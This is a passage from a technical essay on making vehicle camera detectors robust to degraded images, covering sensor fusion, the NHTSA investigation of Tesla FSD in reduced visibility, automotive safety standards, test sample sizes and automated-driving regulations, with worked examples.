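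A small loss on clean images can outweigh a large gain on damaged ones in the overall average. If 1 per cent of frames are damaged, a gain of 10 points on those and a loss of 0.2 on the rest lowers the average by about 0.1 points. A carmaker might still accept that trade if misses in damaged frames come in long runs and misses in clean frames are isolated. The average doesn't reflect this difference, so scores for clean and damaged frames should be reported separately.

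Another approach adjusts the network during use. Many networks normalise the values in each layer by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both recorded in training. Suppose one channel had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and haze changes these to 3 and 1. A value of 4 is now one standard deviation above the mean, but normalising it with the training statistics gives (4 − 4) / 2 = 0. Using statistics from the hazy images gives (4 − 3) / 1 = 1, which restores the contrast with its surroundings.

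This adaptation needs no labels, but it needs enough varied frames to estimate the new statistics. In a traffic jam, the back of a lorry may fill the picture for minutes, and the network would adapt to the lorry. Interference that lasts three frames ends before the estimate is usable, and the adjusted network may then perform worse on clean pictures. Adaptation also changes a network that the manufacturer has already tested, whereas restoration leaves it unchanged and can work on a single frame. Adaptation is better suited to slow, lasting changes such as haze or gradual ageing, provided that the adjustments stay within fixed limits and the original values can be restored.

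### Relying on other sensors

A second sensor can supply information that the camera failed to record, which restoration and adaptation cannot do. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, so darkness and glare don't affect it. LiDAR provides its own light, so it also works at night, although fog can scatter its beam.

Combining sensors helps only if the system gives a damaged camera less weight. A common method weights each measurement by one divided by its variance. Suppose a damaged camera puts a vehicle at 40 metres with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and the radar puts it at 50 metres with a standard deviation of 1. The combined estimate is

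(40/16 + 50/1) / (1/16 + 1/1) = 49.4 metres

If the software still assumes a standard deviation of 1 metre for the camera, as in clear conditions, the estimate becomes 45 metres. The software could raise the camera's assumed error when a soiling or black-pixel monitor triggers an alarm.

Learned fusion can have the same weakness. In RoboBEV's darkness test, BEVFusion would have done slightly better by discarding the dark camera images and using LiDAR alone.

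Other sensors can't fully replace the camera. Radar can't detect the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor can't distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for every detected object would be barely usable. Kühr and colleagues suggest that digital signalling units could also help protect the camera pipeline, and consider their security benefit under-explored. For instance, if a traffic light transmitted its state by radio, the car could use that signal to check an image with false colours.

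A second camera can still capture colour and text, but it may have the same fault as the first. Frost on a windscreen, for example, would block the view of both cameras behind it. Ceccarelli and Secci's experiment with stereo pairs did not cover this case, because one camera always stayed clean.

If the remaining sensors aren't good enough, the car has to slow down, hand over to the driver or stop. A driver-assistance system relies on the driver to take over, but a car without an attentive driver has to reach a safe state by itself. Stopping in a motorway lane can be dangerous, so even a limited fallback must keep enough sensing for the car to reach a safer place.

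### The investigation into Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies only on cameras, so it needs to notice a degraded view in time. Tesla introduced software to detect degraded camera views when it began to stop using radar in mid-2021. In October 2024, the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD after four crashes in reduced visibility.

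By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

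Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Tesla has said that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the degradation from glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek, a news site, says the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that this step typically precedes a recall. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). 快科技's Chinese news item *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) cites Electrek for the reply deadline of 12 August. It adds that NHTSA is examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. By early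 October 2026, news outlets had reported neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

The alleged defect is a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, and NHTSA has not yet reached a final conclusion. The nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because they exclude the occasions when the warning worked. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help to compare the number of crashes with the distance driven. The crash count may be too low, since Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

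The agency asks in its letter how long FSD takes to detect an obscuring condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks which conditions FSD can't recognise, and how far away FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The agency's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can clear, such as rain that the wipers remove.

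Each delay in responding to a degraded image adds to the distance a car needs to stop. A car at 108 kilometres per hour travels 30 metres per second. If the driver takes 2 seconds to respond and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, stopping takes 60 + 75 = 135 metres. If the software needs another second to recognise the degraded view, the distance rises to 165 metres. In fog that hides a stationary vehicle until it is 60 metres away, an alert at that distance would come too late. With the same delays, the car could stop within 60 metres only if it were travelling at about 51 kilometres per hour or less, so the software would have to respond to the fog itself, before any vehicle comes into view.

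## Writing a robustness requirement and showing that it is met

A robustness requirement states how well a detector must perform on damaged images, for example by setting limits for detection distance and warning time. A manufacturer that set these limits before selling the car can more easily answer questions like those in NHTSA's letter. The evidence engineers need to show that a detector meets the requirement depends partly on which safety rule covers the fault.

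### Which rule covers which fault

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers the limits of systems that work as designed. ISO 21448 excludes, among other things, cybersecurity threats and faults that ISO 26262 covers (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, covers attacks.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses unsafe behaviour of road vehicles due to inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements (ISO, 2024). The testing company UL Solutions describes it as an extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO has marked both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 for revision, so the way the standards divide these subjects may change.

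The table places four causes of damage. The placements are judgements.

| Cause | Main rule | Where the border is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Mud on the windscreen | ISO 21448 | ISO 26262 applies if the soiling monitor has crashed |
| Bit flip in the network's weights | ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The chip causes the error, but the network's design determines its effect |
| Accidental EMI | ISO 26262, alongside the immunity tests | ISO 21448 may apply if the specified immunity was too low |
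| Deliberate EMI | UN Regulation 155 | The damage can be identical to that from accidental EMI |

For accidental EMI, suppose the specification requires the camera to withstand a field of 100 volts per metre (V/m). If a field of 60 V/m spoils the image, the camera is malfunctioning. If it takes 150 V/m to spoil the image, the camera meets its specification, and engineers have to ask whether the 100 V/m requirement was high enough for the road, a question closer to the subject of ISO 21448.

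Deliberate EMI does not fit neatly under a cybersecurity rule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles, requires protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with UN Regulation 155. That phrase describes an intruder on the car's network better than an electromagnetic field aimed at a camera cable. But UN Regulation 155's own list of threats includes using a magnet to falsify a sensor's reading, which is similar to signal injection.

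A car can't detect whether EMI is accidental or deliberate, so one requirement can cover detecting and responding to the damage from both. The supporting evidence has to differ because engineers could in principle measure how often accidental EMI occurs, whereas an attacker chooses the time and place.

Draft guidance for the UN's new regulation on automated driving puts less weight on these distinctions. One proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, gives "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" no distinct meanings. Together, the terms cover any failure in the system's ability to drive within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work.

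### What the hardware targets count

ISO 26262 gives each safety goal, such as "the car brakes for a pedestrian in its path", an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the least strict, to D. The chip maker Infineon lists the 2018 edition's targets for random hardware failures, shown here with the failure rates converted to FIT (failures per billion hours):

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
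|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that violate the safety goal (FIT) | Below 100 | Below 100 | Below 10 |
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |

The failure-rate target is mandatory for ASIL C and D but only recommended for ASIL B, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*.

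The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that comes from faults that can't violate the safety goal by themselves, because they are harmless or because a safety mechanism controls them. If the safety-related hardware has a failure rate of 600 FIT, ASIL D allows at most 6 FIT from uncontrolled single faults. The latent-fault metric concerns faults that do harm only in combination with another, such as a broken error-correction circuit in the memory. Once uncontrolled single faults are excluded, it is the share of the remaining failure rate that comes from faults that don't stay hidden.

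Random bit flips count towards these targets. The processor in the earlier example, with 7.5 dangerous failures per billion hours (7.5 FIT), would use up three quarters of the 10 FIT that ASIL D allows.

A detector's mistakes on a hazy picture count for nothing, because no hardware has failed. ISO (2011) states that ISO 26262 does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems. Suppose a car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 100 hours, haze is present 1 per cent of the time, and the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in haze. The rate of misses is

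0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is 100 per billion hours, ten times the ASIL D figure, even with every chip working perfectly. It isn't a crash rate, because radar or the driver may make up for many of these misses. But the ASIL D figure covers only random hardware failures, so a supplier can't use it to prove robustness to haze or dirt.

### From noise factors to a grid

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a method for finding the conditions that a requirement should cover. Theirs is a position paper, with assumed expert judgements and no experiments. The method has four main steps:

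1. Start from the 30 noise factors of Li and colleagues, and select those that change the intensity or position of pixels and matter for the detector's task. The example table has 22.
2. Give each factor two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high", and note which factors tend to occur together.
3. Within each of the five groups of factors, list every feasible combination of states. Each combination is one row of a grid.
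4. Attach a performance requirement to each row.

| Group | Factors | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | 5 | 72 |
| Change over time | 4 | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | 12 |
| System interaction | 4 | 24 |

The example requirement applies when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. The detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, under all the conditions in a given row of the usage grid. The first row describes an undamaged camera, the second an altered vehicle setting, and the third a light scratch on the lens. Each performance claim is tied to a stated condition, so an assessor can see whether each condition has supporting evidence.

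The number of rows depends on how strictly the engineers apply the links between factors. The usage factors have 144 combinations, and excluding those in which an impact leaves the camera in place gives the published 108. Shahbeigi and colleagues also link scratches to obstructions and vehicle settings to misplacement, but the second and third rows contain an altered setting and a scratch on their own. If scratches could occur only with obstructions, and altered settings only with misplacement, 70 rows would remain.

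The five grids have 252 rows in total, but each row varies the factors of only one group. Combining every row of each grid with every row of the others would give

72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 ≈ 80.6 million

No team could test that many, but the 252 rows leave out important combinations. Obstructions belong to the usage group and windscreen distortion to the system interaction group, so no row contains both, although Li and colleagues found that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Only 40 of the 231 possible pairs of the 22 factors lie within a single group.

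Pairwise coverage, a technique from software testing, offers a compromise. The tester chooses rows so that every pair of states from different factors occurs together at least once. With 22 factors of two or three states each, fewer than 30 rows are enough. Each row contains many faults, which makes a poor result hard to explain. A problem that occurs only when three particular faults combine can also go undetected. Testers could therefore add rows for combinations that are common on the road, such as condensation with a low sun.

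The selection step has a more serious gap. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave out factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these do not directly change image content. This removes a whole class of transient faults, and a detector can't find a pedestrian in a frame that never arrives, even if the frames that do arrive are sound. The remaining states also have no duration, so an obstruction that lasts one frame has the same row as one that lasts all day. A sixth grid could cover timing with only nine more rows, by combining three delays (none, 0.1 and 0.5 seconds) with three runs of lost frames (none, 1 and 10).

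The states also need careful definitions. In one example, scratching is "low" if the AI can still detect objects adequately and "high" if it impairs detection, so every detector would pass at "low" and fail at "high" by definition. Defining the levels by a physical quantity, such as the scratched share of the lens area, avoids this.

### Rewriting a vague requirement

A requirement that "the detector shall be robust to camera noise" is impossible to check, because it doesn't specify how much noise or how many misses are acceptable. The version below is an invented example that uses the hot sensor from the noise model.

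| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Object | An adult in the car's path on a lit street at night |
| Distance | 40 metres ahead when timing starts, with the car at 50 km/h or less |
| Fault | High dark charge in a hot image sensor |
| Severity | Up to 640 electrons per exposure, for a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 3.7 at a signal of 100 electrons |
| Duration | Every frame of the approach |
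| Detection time | Within 0.5 seconds, a box with an overlap of at least 0.5 and a confidence above the car's own threshold |
| Allowed miss rate | Below 0.1 per cent of approaches, shown at 95 per cent confidence |
| Fallback | If the dark charge stays above 500 electrons for 1 second, the car slows to 30 km/h or less within 5 seconds and logs the event |

The detection distance must be long enough for the car to stop after the time allowed for detection. For emergency braking, the European Commission assumes 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach a full deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car then needs about 19.5 metres to stop, plus the 6.9 metres it travels during the half-second of detection. The total of about 26.5 metres leaves 13.5 metres to spare. If a wet road allows only 4 metres per second squared, the total rises to 34.5 metres,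 still short of the pedestrian.

The fallback starts at 500 electrons so that the car slows down before the sensor leaves the tested range. If dark charge doubles every 8 degrees, the sensor has to warm by almost 3 degrees for the charge to rise from 500 to 640 electrons, which should take much longer than six seconds. The optically black pixels can measure the dark charge, so a tester can check the fallback by heating the camera. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car needs only about 12 metres to detect the pedestrian and stop.

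Lost frames need a separate requirement with a different duration. If a camera running at 30 frames per second loses ten frames just as the pedestrian comes within 40 metres, the car travels another 4.6 metres before the detector receives a picture, and the total distance grows to about 31 metres. The spare 13.5 metres would cover a gap of up to 29 frames on a dry road.

### How many approaches to test

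If the detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the probability that it misses none in n independent approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, n must be large enough that a detector with exactly that miss rate would get through without a miss at most 5 per cent of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

About 3,000 approaches without a miss are therefore enough. As a rule of thumb, the number is 3 divided by the permitted miss rate.

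A detector with a true miss rate of 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still fail this test about 26 per cent of the time by missing at least one pedestrian in 2,995 approaches. If the tester instead runs about 4,740 approaches and allows one miss, the confidence is the same and this detector would pass 92 per cent of the time. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because extending a failed test until it passes would weaken the confidence.

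Video frames can't serve as the trials. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames last 100 seconds and might show a single pedestrian in one coat, against one background. If the detector finds the pedestrian in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, since hardly anything has changed. When a test consists of clips of m frames, and the results within a clip have an average correlation ρ, the number of frames is worth roughly

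n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. For 3,000 frames in clips of 100 with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 3,000 / 50.5, or about 59 trials. If the detector misses nothing, the result supports a miss rate below 5 per cent, not below 0.1 per cent.

The example requirement avoids this problem by counting approaches, but the approaches must differ in pedestrian, place, clothing and traffic. Adding new random noise to the same recording 3,000 times would test the noise thoroughly but cover only one street scene. Using one camera throughout would also miss differences between cameras, such as the positions of hot pixels.

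Few teams could film 3,000 suitable approaches with a hot sensor. A team could instead record them with a cool sensor and add the dark charge to the raw data, after checking the simulation against a smaller set of real hot-sensor recordings. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

The requirement covers one row of one grid. Repeating the test for all 252 rows would take about 755,000 approaches, and testing all 80.6 million combinations would take about 240 billion. Testers can instead use small samples to find the worst rows and run the full test only on those. This assumes that the other rows are no worse, and the safety argument should state that assumption.

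### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that rates the safety of new cars, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests in 2026. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues explain in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that the standard tests use tightly controlled speeds and positions, while the layers vary the conditions.

The decision and control category includes small changes in the other vehicle's speed, acceleration, position or heading, and the use of a human driver instead of a steering robot. These variations generally need tests on a proving ground. The perception category covers unusual-looking vehicles, darkness down to 1 lux, glare from the sun or headlights, roadside clutter, rain, fog, dirt, ice and humidity. Manufacturers often submit data from public roads for these conditions.

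Perez and colleagues measured how the track-testable layers affect a production-grade camera and a long-range radar, both mounted on a saloon car. Satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres gave the target's true location. Darkness clearly reduced the camera's detection rate and made its estimates of distance and closing speed less accurate. Changing the target's heading lowered the camera's detection rate between 100 and 150 metres and increased its distance error at closer range. The other layers had no significant effect on the camera, and the radar showed only slight effects in a few tests. In most of the crossing tests, neither sensor detected the target early enough to show whether a layer made a difference.

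Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control logic, without buying better sensors. The measurements do not fully support this conclusion. The study did not test rain, fog, dirt or ice, and the team expects the layers that rely on road data to affect perception significantly. One of the researchers works for Euro NCAP, and most of the others work for a company that runs such tests.

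The study's detection rate also does not count lost frames. It divides the number of moments at which the sensor detects the target by the number at which the sensor produces any output, so a camera that loses half its frames but detects the car in all the others would score 100 per cent. A robustness requirement that uses this measure should instead divide by the number of frames the camera was supposed to deliver.

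A Euro NCAP rating can encourage manufacturers to improve their cars, but it isn't a condition for selling them. Approval depends on the law.

### Current rules for automated driving

The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, since amended by the European Commission, require the driving system to diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If a failure prevents it from driving, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must also recognise when rain, snow, fog or poor light takes it outside its operational design domain (ODD). Manufacturers need processes to manage wear over the vehicle's lifetime, "especially for sensors". The rules don't set an image quality or a miss rate for cameras.

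A soiled camera could trigger any of these duties. The system has to stop if it can no longer drive safely; otherwise it has to respond safely but need not stop. The manufacturer therefore needs a measured boundary between the two cases, which a requirement with a stated severity can provide.

Under the UN's rules on driver control assistance systems (reproduced in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle throughout. So the requirement for these systems should include the time between the damage and a clear warning.

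In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists audited safety management, credible test tools, continuous monitoring and a data recorder among the manufacturers' duties. It reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. However, one of the two instruments, UN Regulation 185, can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, because a United Nations notice (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object.

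Under the new regulation, manufacturers must submit a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply the human-driver standard, with no approach presumed better. GlobalAutoRegs lists the guidance for the forum's November 2026 session.

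China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. A Level 3 system drives the car but may hand control back to a person. If that person fails to take over, the car must try to stop safely at the roadside, or at least stop in its lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe. A damaged camera might leave the car unable to find the roadside, so the manufacturer has to know which sensors each kind of stop needs.

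### Fixed limits and risk targets

A fixed limit, such as the 0.1 per cent in the example, lets two laboratories test the same detector and reach the same verdict, without knowing how often sensors overheat. But manufacturers can tune a detector to the tested conditions, and a limit can be impossible to meet if it doesn't specify how severe those conditions may be. The European Commission requires a driverless car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in at a relative speed of 50 kilometres per hour with at least 1.41 seconds left before a collision, "independently of environmental conditions". The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Without that condition, it would also cover a vehicle hidden by fog.

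A risk target is based on how much harm society will accept. The Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure for bringing automated vehicles to market, and lets manufacturers use other measures if they can justify them. No manufacturer could demonstrate this figure directly before launch. Supporting it at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, which is equivalent to 1,000 cars driving non-stop for 3.4 years. A software update during that time could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

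Engineers can combine the two approaches by deriving the fixed limit from the risk target. Suppose a manufacturer allows the hot sensor a tenth of the Commission's figure, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. As before, the car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 100 hours. The sensor is hot for 1 per cent of that time, the radar fails to make up for one miss in ten, and every remaining miss is fatal. The highest acceptable miss rate is then

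10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.001

which is the 0.1 per cent in the requirement. If the sensor is hot for 10 per cent of the time, perhaps in a warmer country, the limit drops to 0.01 per cent and the test grows to about 30,000 approaches.

The combined method seems the better choice, because assessors get a limit they can test and can see the assumptions behind it. Its weakness is the exposure figure, which is still a guess for most camera faults. Monitoring in service could replace the guess with a measurement, but only if the car records the right events. The Commission's 2022 text requires a record of failures, collisions, emergency manoeuvres and safe stops. It doesn't require a record of a burst of striped frames that leads to none of these, so a manufacturer that wants to know how often such bursts occur will have to log them voluntarily.
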